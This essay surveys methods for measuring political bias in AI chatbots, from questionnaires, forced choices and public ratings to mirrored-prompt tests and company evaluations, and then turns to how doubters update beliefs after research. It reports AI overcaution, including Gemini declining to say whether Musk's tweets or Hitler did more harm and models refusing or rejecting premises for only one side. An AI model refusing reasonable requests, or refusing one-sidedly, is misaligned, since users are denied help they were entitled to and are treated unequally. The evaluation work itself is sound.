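Most arguments about slant rely on one of these standards, often without naming it:

- **Equal treatment:** a liberal and a conservative who make mirrored requests should get equally good help.
- **The midpoint of public opinion:** a model's answers should fall about halfway between the two sides' views.
- **Accuracy:** a model should get the facts right, whichever side they help.
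- **Refusal to take sides:** a model should set out the arguments and leave the judgment to the user.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) quotes an answer that would be rated differently under these standards. When asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition because it "shows that human life is always valuable". Suppose the same model would write an equally good case for executions if asked.

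| Standard | Verdict on the answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Passes | Each side can get equally good help |
| Midpoint of public opinion | Fails, to the left | Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades |
| Accuracy | No verdict | The value of a murderer's life isn't a factual question |
| Refusal to take sides | Fails | The model recommended a policy |

On a more factual question, such as whether tariffs raise prices, a plain "yes" could pass the accuracy test and fail the other three. Refusing to take sides can also be a mistake. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm.

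### Giving models a questionnaire

The easiest way to measure political slant is to give the model a survey. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Researchers paste each one into a prompt and record whether the model strongly disagrees, disagrees, agrees or strongly agrees. The quiz offers no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into a position on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

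Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had pushed models to choose an answer. When they tried ten models without pushing, four never chose one of the options, and even the most compliant failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these unusable replies, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Those replies meet the standard of not taking sides, but the test can't score them unless researchers push the model to choose an option.

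The wording of the question also changed the result. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when the researchers asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when they asked for its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two models to write something longer, such as a blog post with a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 statements, and a model from the company Mistral reversed on 23. Every reversal was from agreeing to disagreeing, so the questionnaire may partly measure the models' habit of choosing "agree".

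These models are long obsolete. The test still has some use, because both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado which found that models lean in a consistent direction across different questionnaires. A questionnaire is therefore better evidence of which way a model leans than of how far. Scores near the center also need careful interpretation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that very small models get such scores by responding only weakly to the content of the statements.

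### Forced choices before the midterms

In a forced-choice test during the 2026 midterm campaign, Convovo, a research and design studio led by a Cornell professor, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7, from Musk's company SpaceXAI, named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it wasn't just picking likely winners. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

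A study of real users supports OpenAI's objection. In the last four days before the election, a Princeton group had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Both studies can be right, because GPT seems to lean heavily towards Democrats when someone makes it choose, but ChatGPT users rarely see it choose. Voters who see only the 97% in a headline therefore learn little about the answers they are likely to get.

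### Asking people in both parties

In a 2025 study, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans whether each answer they saw was slanted and in which direction. A model's slant score is the average of its ratings.

Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, because a Republican who distrusts technology companies might call almost any answer liberal, but a Democrat has no such motive. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted and of higher quality.

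This method measures how answers look to Americans, and Hall acknowledges that an answer people find neutral may be wrong. The ranking of companies also changed quickly. OpenAI's models looked the most slanted in the first results, but Grok did in a rerun on models released by late summer 2025. Large surveys are too expensive to repeat for every new model.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead measured whether people approved of an answer. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to 200 prompts, some calm and some angry, drawn from Reddit posts on 20 issues. The raters didn't know which model wrote each answer. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party, because many people are liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On their scale, 0 is strong disapproval and 1 is strong approval.

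| Source of the answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but conservatives liked them no more than GPT's and liberals liked them much less. A company could close the gap in approval by giving answers that both sides dislike equally. Stray and colleagues therefore look first for answers that nobody could improve for one side without making them worse for the other. They then define the neutral answer as the one among these with the most equal approval. The answer that gave both sides' arguments was neutral by this definition on 12 of the 20 issues.

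On average, people's approval of the two-sided answer was less than 10% below their approval of an answer that argued only for their own side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Because the answers gave each side a paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute drops this large to people who disapprove of hearing the other side at all.

### Mirrored requests

Tests of equal treatment use pairs of prompts. For example, a researcher asks a model for a persuasive essay supporting a Republican health policy and another supporting a Democratic one, then compares the two. The largest published test of this kind, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories and jokes as well as essays.

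The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Separate scores measure how often a model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses. Even-handedness ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's own models at 94% and 95%.

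Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, which raises the usual worry about a company testing its own product. It published the prompts and grading instructions, and compared the grades with those from OpenAI's GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while people agreed on 85% in a similar exercise.

That shows the grading is consistent, but graders trained on similar text could share a bias. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left material but only 2.0% of far-right material. Hall adds that AI grades of political bias often differ from the public's.

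Anthropic disclosed another weakness in the comparison between companies. It ran Claude with the hidden instructions from its consumer app, which it had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Some of Claude's five-point lead over GPT-5 could therefore come from the instructions.

Refusals also make bias harder to measure. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because one of them, GPT-5, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models with mirrored requests about countries in conflict. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for one country but accepted it for the other in 14% and 22% of pairs. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made both versions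 look much less biased. Researchers need to decide before they see the results whether to count a one-sided refusal as bias or as missing data.

### A worked example

Suppose, in an example with invented ratings, that a team asks a model for a persuasive case for requiring identification to vote and another against it. Ten Republicans and ten Democrats rate how well each answer serves the person who asked for it, from 0 to 10. The slant score is the rating of the case against voter ID minus the rating of the case for it, so a positive score means the raters thought the model served the liberal request better.

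| Judges | Case for voter ID | Case against voter ID | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans only | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Democrats only | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Half from each party | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Three-quarters Republican | 5.5 | 7.5 | +2 |
| Three-quarters Democratic | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Republicans think the model left out the best arguments for voter ID, and Democrats think it left out some of the best arguments against it. The measured slant therefore depends on the mix of Republicans and Democrats on the panel, even though the model's answers are the same in every row. A panel with three Democrats for each Republican finds no slant. If the team counts any gap of up to one point as even-handed, the model passes with a panel of equal numbers from each party and fails with a mostly Republican one.

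Even with an equal panel, the average can hide disagreement between the parties. If Republicans had scored the pair at +3 and Democrats at −3, the average would be zero, and the team would report perfect balance although every judge thought the model had treated their side unfairly. The team should publish each party's score as well as the average, and could require a model to pass with both parties' judges.

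### OpenAI's definition and test

OpenAI tested how its models respond when users bring their own politics into a question. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five angles: liberal and charged, liberal and mild, neutral, conservative and mild, and conservative and charged. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and looked for five faults:

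- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its models were close to objective on neutral and mild prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138.

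In OpenAI's evaluation, strongly charged liberal prompts distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones. The models may really respond differently to the two sides, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. One liberal example mentions "racist border militarization" and dying children, and its conservative counterpart describes an invasion. OpenAI wrote both prompts, and people could disagree about whether they are equally charged.

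OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Conservative critics weren't persuaded. MRC Free Speech America (2025) replied that its own prompts had produced biased answers without using charged wording. In one prompt, it told ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for that year's government shutdown. The wording is calm, but the one-word limit rules out a balanced answer, so the prompt has the same flaw as the questionnaires.

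### Newer results for current models

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six newer models questions from the Westwood study. A reporter sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, argued only for the left far more often than only for the right. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

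The *Post* had told the models to answer in at most 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides. A blogger reran the test on two of the models and removed the constraints one at a time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives the results:

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published figures | 80% | 43% |
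| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

One of the *Post*'s other instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. The blogger suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided arguments, though the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

The last row depends on a judgment about which questions are fair. The *Post* had asked, for example, whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer. The blogger kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one. The rule is sensible, but the blogger applied it after the *Post* had published and openly wanted to rebut President Trump's accusations against AI companies. A conservative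 reader has some reason to want the rule fixed in advance.

The lean remained even without the one-sided answers. The blogger had two newer models grade the remaining answers more strictly. They judged 67% of GPT-5.5's answers to be at least somewhat left of center, though most of those were only moderately so, compared with 16% of Claude's. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so GPT-5.5's answers can usually give both sides and also usually lean left.

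Three of the tests covered models from the same four companies, though not the same versions. Most of the figures for the *Post*'s test come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Test | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025: even-handedness | 89% | 94–95% | 97% | 96% |
| Stray and colleagues, May 2026: liberal approval minus conservative approval | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
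| Schaul, June 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |

OpenAI's model did worst of the four every time, and that consistency is much better evidence than any single percentage. Grok's position is less clear. It looked balanced in two of these tests, left-leaning in the *Post*'s and strongly Republican when Convovo made it choose. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that their results generally didn't change as Washington's politics shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

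Testers who use a fresh account also miss the effect of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The Princeton group's 160 volunteers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges scored the answers for slant. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly by changing what the answers emphasized. The effect is tiny, and the analysis is preliminary.

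Few of these tests check facts, but Forum AI's study of more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots did. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were biased.

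### The order against "woke AI"

These measurements can affect US government contracts. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies must put these principles into new contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the company violated the principles and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company pays the cost of removing the model.

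The Office of Management and Budget provided the details in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask vendors for documents on how they trained a model and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. National security systems are exempt, though Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to those systems too. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force since 11 March 2026. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

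The rules cover only what the government buys. They also combine two of the rival standards, accuracy and refusal to take sides, which can conflict. The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, but none of the tests above measures intent. A model can lean left because of its training text without anyone intending it, so even the *Post*'s 80% wouldn't prove a violation. A company that gets to choose which test scores to submit will presumably choose flattering ones.

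### What opponents could agree on

A conservative who thinks the models are biased and a liberal who thinks the accusation is a pretext could still design a test together. Each would write half the prompts, and the other could reject any pair that wasn't a fair mirror image. They would base the prompts on questions people really ask, ban word limits and forced choices, and adopt something like the 30% rule before seeing any answers. They would also have volunteers ask some of the questions from their own accounts, with memory on and off.

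Half the judges would come from each party, and none would know which model wrote an answer. An AI grader could replace them later, which would make it affordable to test each new model. The team would switch only after the grader had accurately predicted how judges from each party rated answers it hadn't seen. If it predicted Democrats' ratings well but Republicans' badly, the team would keep paying human judges.

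The number of prompts matters as much as the number of judges. Suppose slant scores have a standard deviation of two points across prompt pairs. The 95% confidence interval for a model's average score then extends about 0.7 points either way with 30 pairs (1.96 × 2/√30) and about 0.3 with 200. If both sides had agreed that half a point matters, 30 pairs would be too few to tell whether a model scoring near zero was acceptable.

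The team wouldn't need to agree on one scoring standard, because it could report a result for each: the gap in help between mirrored requests, each party's rating of slant, the error rate on questions whose answers both sides accept, and the share of answers that take a side. An arbiter would hold the list of factual questions, and any whose answer either side disputed would go into a separate group. The conservative could then say that a model leans left by the public's ratings and the liberal that it helps both sides equally, and neither could accuse the other of inventing the numbers.

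### What no experiment can settle

Such a test can't show which standard is right or whose midpoint to use. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of 148,000 AI-written texts on Swedish issues, in which every model except Grok usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Several of those five came from companies whose models Americans tend to see as left-leaning. A company that sells one model in both countries can't put it at both midpoints unless it changes the answers by country. Midpoints also move over time, so a model could end up left of the American midpoint even if its answers stayed the same.

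Data also cannot settle how strong the evidence must be before a model should stop presenting two sides, or whether neutrality is worth having. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, told the *Post* that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Others object that a model that is always neutral tends to support the status quo. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts that true neutrality is impossible and proposes eight ways to approximate it, each with its own drawbacks.

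Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested letting users adjust the model, since "neutral" means different things to different people. But people can still disagree about whether a model that adapts to its user is biased. ChatGPT drifts slightly towards each user's party, which may be acceptable if neutrality means equal treatment, because Democrats and Republicans both get it. If neutrality means refusing to take sides, the model is biased with both groups.

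## Whether doubters change their minds when the design is strong

Skeptics might ignore a test of political slant even if a liberal and a conservative ran it together and neither could find fault with it. A research team can measure whether this happens, and should expect the result to differ by audience. Rival researchers have a published position to defend, other experts know the methods but have less at stake, officials have to act on the result, and most of the public will see only a short summary.

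### Rival researchers and other experts

Rivals seldom report clearly changing their minds after adversarial collaborations, and researchers who analyse the same data separately can also be slow to do so. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes teams that tested whether religious people report greater well-being. After doing their own analysis, 45% of the teams thought the hypothesis more likely than before, 10% thought it less likely and 45% hadn't changed their minds. But nearly three-quarters had believed it at the start, so these figures are little evidence of how doubters respond.

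The evidence on experts in general is better. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists while large projects repeated well-known experiments. Each psychologist read about one to three of the original studies, then estimated the size of each effect and the chance that it was more than trivial, defined as larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. A year to 18 months later, they read the replication results and answered again.

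McDiarmid also calculated how far each person should have moved. In one example, a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, with an 85% chance that it exceeds 0.1. If that belief follows a bell curve, the curve's standard deviation is about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes' rule weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error, so the new estimate is

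(0.25 × 47.6 + 0.05 × 400) ÷ 447.6 ≈ 0.07.

The chance that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to 27%. The table gives the real psychologists' averages. Only some of them, chosen at random, had predicted how they would react to possible results.

| Average belief that the effect was more than trivial | When the replication should have lowered belief | When it should have raised belief |
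|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| What people predicted they would believe | 31% | 70% |
| After the replication | 28% | 80% |
| What Bayes' rule implied | 5% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists changed their beliefs about 60% as much as they should have when the new evidence counted against the original finding, and about 40% as much when it supported the finding.

The Bayesian benchmark assumes that the psychologists fully trusted the replication. Someone who started with 63% belief in the effect and thought there was a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative would end up near 28% without any bias. But such doubts can't easily explain the whole shortfall in updating, because even when psychologists gave a replication top marks for quality and for similarity to the original, their belief in the effect averaged 17%, where Bayes' rule implied 4%.

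McDiarmid found little sign that people were protecting findings they cared about. They didn't become noticeably more critical of a replication's methods after an unwelcome result. Among people who began with the same belief, those more invested in the finding were only slightly more confident in it afterward. People also changed their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use conditional forecasts. But most were judging other people's experiments, and no political side stood to gain from the answers. About a quarter of those who completed the first survey didn't respond to the invitation to the second.

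Experts respond much less to the word "preregistered" than to a replication. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave researchers invented sets of four experiments. The researchers believed a theory less when they assumed p-hacking, but preregistering the replications did not make them believe it more. It may be reasonable not to take preregistration as proof that nobody p-hacked, since so many teams depart from their plans without saying so.

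In the registered report *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether labeling a study as preregistered affects trust in it. They asked psychology researchers to rate their trust in an invented caffeine study from 1 to 9. Depending on the group, the text described no advance plan, a public plan, or a journal's acceptance of the protocol before the study began. It also said whether the reader had worked with the author before.

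As planned, Field and colleagues excluded the 68% of the 654 people who finished but couldn't correctly answer two questions about what they had just read. In the groups that read about a public plan, 89% failed. Results from the remaining 209 people were inconclusive. With everyone included, average trust was about 4.9 without a plan, 5.3 with one and 5.2 for a registered report. These differences are at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the analysis of the full sample was also inconclusive. The check questions may have been confusing, but the failures also suggest that a sentence about preregistration is easy to miss, even for researchers.

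### Officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their towns. They could then give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to see the results of a real trial. On average they offered tickets worth about $36, and slightly more for larger studies.

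On average, officials who saw a result gave it about a third of the weight and their earlier guess two-thirds. A mayor who expected an effect of 0.6 standard deviations and read about a trial that found 0.3 would settle on about 0.5. But 28% of officials didn't move at all, 15% moved away from the evidence and 13% overshot it. Hjort and colleagues hadn't asked how sure officials were of their earlier guesses, so they couldn't say how far anyone should have moved. They found little evidence that officials favoured results that confirmed their views.

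The other experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town used such letters by ten percentage points, from 32%. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, being invited raised the chance by about four points on average. Some mayors may have responded to hearing about the letters rather than to the evidence that they work.

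This is a rare randomised experiment in which research changed policy, but it was an easy case because the letters are cheap and no party is known for opposing them. The mayors also heard about the letters from a nonpartisan association of their own municipalities. Hjort and colleagues list the credibility of different sources as an open question, and it may be the main one for charged topics in AI.

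Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest aid staff and researchers. The policymakers expected development programs to work better than the researchers did, and with more confidence, although they knew less about the programs. All three groups responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculated that these habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than they should, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow.

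People gave more weight to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, so a report for officials should give both. But people can be too impressed by a large sample. The eight-week field experiment on AI persuasion was far smaller than the British survey experiments, yet it is the better guide to what a chatbot does in daily life.

### The public

*Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 survey in which 68% of American respondents said that, when they decide whether to believe a finding, it matters whether scientists share their data and methods. 63% said the same about disclosing funding. Only 7% of the people contacted took part, and people may not be persuaded by the things they say matter to them.

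The experimental results are less clear. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) told people recruited online about the project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Some read that 39 had replicated, and others read that 83 had. The researchers then tried to restore the trust that the lower figure had damaged.

| What people read | Difference in trust in psychologists, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
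|---|---|---|
| 83 studies replicated, compared with 39 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.79 |
| The same comparison with new participants | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.76 |
| 39 replicated but psychology is now more open, compared with 39 alone | 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.39 |
| 39 replicated but 83 did in a later project, compared with 39 alone | 0.15 | −0.14 to 0.44 |

News of failed replications clearly lowered trust. Attempts to restore it had no significant effect, though the confidence intervals don't rule out a useful one. Explaining the failures didn't help either. People who read that the failures came from researchers' questionable practices trusted psychologists less than people who read that they came from small differences between experiments (a gap of 0.31).

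Tests of whether openness in a particular study increases trust have had mixed results. Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues (2022), in *Open science and public trust in science*, surveyed 504 Germans and ran an experiment with 588 others. They concluded that open practices can increase trust, but the experimental results were inconsistent, and the review *The societal impact of Open Science* calls them inconclusive. Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists*, showed student teachers, social scientists and members of the public badges that mark research as open. The badges had less effect on the public than on the other two groups.

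One explanation is that people don't know what the practices are for. *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, a summary of the Rosman studies by the German library ZBW, recommends explaining the practices. Researchers who presented at SIPS (2025), a conference on improving psychology, tried this with 276 Austrians. They introduced open science before showing summaries of findings, and the practices still didn't raise trust. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

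Even when people notice good methods, they may not act on them. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed people fictional criminal cases with summaries of memory research that pointed towards innocence. They ran two experiments, each once with about 90 people with doctorates and once with about 90 laypeople. Both groups found studies of about 1,000 people more reliable than studies of about ten, but preregistration didn't sway either group. Only people with doctorates gave more credit to replications and meta-analyses. None of these features changed either group's judgments of whether the suspect was guilty.

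Open research practices also don't seem to resolve doubts about who funded a study. Doctors discounted company-funded drug trials whether the methods were good or bad, and Rosman and colleagues found no evidence that open practices offset the harm that private funding may do to trust. An AI company that publishes its data should still expect people to ask who funded the research.

None of these experiments tested whether people are more willing to believe a study when its authors come from both political sides. This seems likely, because a reader who suspects one author of bias can look to the other. But preregistration also seemed likely to raise trust, so a team that recruits opponents as coauthors should test whether doing so makes readers trust the study more.

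### Why openness can lower trust

Openness makes readers aware of problems they didn't know existed. In an experiment by Anvari and Lakens (2018), described by Wingen, 1,129 people learned about psychology's failed replications or about other aspects of the field. Those who also heard about the reforms trusted future research less than those who heard only about the failures. Altenmüller, Nuding and colleagues (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, relay three possible reasons. Readers may have been surprised that basic precautions weren't already normal, or may have found the reforms too weak. The wording may also have caused the result, because the text about reforms opened with the failures while the others opened with the history of psychology.

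On political questions, openness also helps hostile readers attack the research. A list of departures from the plan saves them the work of finding those departures, and public data let them look for the one analysis that reverses the result. Wingen and colleagues cite research in which modest amounts of scientific dissent reduced public support for government policies. So two opponents who agree on the main finding and then list what they still dispute may weaken the case for acting on that finding.

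The usual reply is that researchers should aim for warranted trust, which depends on the quality of the work. Wingen argues that blind trust in science is undesirable and that people need help telling tentative findings from established ones. On this view, average trust is the wrong measure. If readers rate a good study 6 out of 10 and a bad one 5, a glossy press release for each might raise the scores to 7 and 6. Full disclosure might instead change them to 6.5 and 3, which would lower average trust but make readers much better at telling the two studies apart.

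The reply is right about the goal, but its argument holds only if both studies disclose their faults. If only the good study does, its team may lose trust it deserves over small flaws, while readers never learn of the bad study's large ones. Journals and funders can prevent this by requiring the same disclosures from everyone, but a single team can't.

Admitting a fault may do a research team less harm than having a critic discover it. Altenmüller and colleagues found that researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy to the public. *Facets of Trust in Science*, a survey of 564 Austrians, found that people can regard researchers as ethical and competent even when their results are inconsistent.

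### Reporting a result to people who doubt it

Nobody in these experiments tested a whole package of reporting steps, so the advice here is partly inference. A team that includes opponents should begin its report with a joint statement that both sides have signed. It should put what they agree on before what they dispute, and set the result against what each of them predicted. For the invented experiment that compared votes in 700 precincts, it might read:

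> Before the election, one of us expected the chatbots to create a two-point gap between the two sets of precincts, and the other expected no gap. The gap was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.6. Among people we paid to have the conversations, the gap was six points. We both accept that the conversations change votes, but that at this budget too few people choose to have them to make a difference. We disagree about whether a larger campaign would do better.

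The predictions guard against hindsight and show readers how surprising the result is, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial did.

The report should name a contact from each side. A conservative journalist who distrusts academics can then call the conservative author and ask what the team got wrong. Both contacts need to be free to answer, and both should approve the press release, since publicity from a funder or university can undermine a careful article. Meta's statement about its election research, for example, drew news coverage of its own.

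Labels such as "preregistered" should come with a short explanation of what they prevented. A stranger learns more from "We chose this question as the main outcome in March, before anyone had voted" than from a badge, though the Austrian result is a reason not to expect much from such explanations.

### Testing whether a study persuaded skeptics

A team can find out whether its study changed minds by surveying people before and after publication. The first survey has to start before anyone knows the result. It should include people with strong views in both directions, for example those who think there is less than a 30% chance that a chatbot can move real votes by a stated amount and those who think the chance is more than 70%. The skeptics are then whichever group the result contradicts.

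Everyone states a belief as a percentage, says how far they trust the team, and records what they would believe after each possible result. When the result is ready, the team randomly divides the skeptics into three groups. One group answers the survey again before reading anything about the study, another answers after reading a summary of the result, and the third answers after reading the same summary with a paragraph explaining that opponents designed the study together. Everything people read is true, and everyone gets the full report at the end.

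These are invented results for skeptics who doubted that a chatbot could move votes, after a study found that it could:

| What skeptics read before answering again | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the study | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| The result | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| The result and who designed the study | 20% | 36% | 16 points |

The control group, which read nothing, is needed because people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. Outside events can also change everyone's views, as may have happened among the forecasters who revised their estimates of a disease outbreak. After subtracting the change in the control group, the result moved skeptics by eight points, and learning about the opponents moved them by another six. If they had predicted that such a result would take them to 45%, they moved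 much less than they expected.

If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the team needs about 340 skeptics in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A fourth group could read about a real but weaker study that reached a similar conclusion. If the weaker study persuades skeptics just as well, they are responding to the conclusion and not to the quality of the evidence, so the strong study gained their trust for the wrong reason.

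The survey should also ask people to act on their opinions, because people in the guilt experiment changed their ratings of the research without changing their verdicts. Each person could divide a small real donation between two groups that campaign on opposite sides of the question. A second follow-up a month later would show whether any change lasts.

There are too few rival researchers and officials to divide into groups like this, so the team can instead compare each person's later belief with their recorded forecast, as McDiarmid did. Projects with several laboratories can also test whether people give their own data too much weight. In Metascience's *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, 214 scientists reported their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and again after seeing everyone else's.

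The angriest skeptics are probably the most likely to ignore the second survey, so the team should repeat the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out kept their original belief. The team should also let someone else run the survey, preferably the collaborator whose side lost, because the winning side would want the results to show that it had persuaded people.
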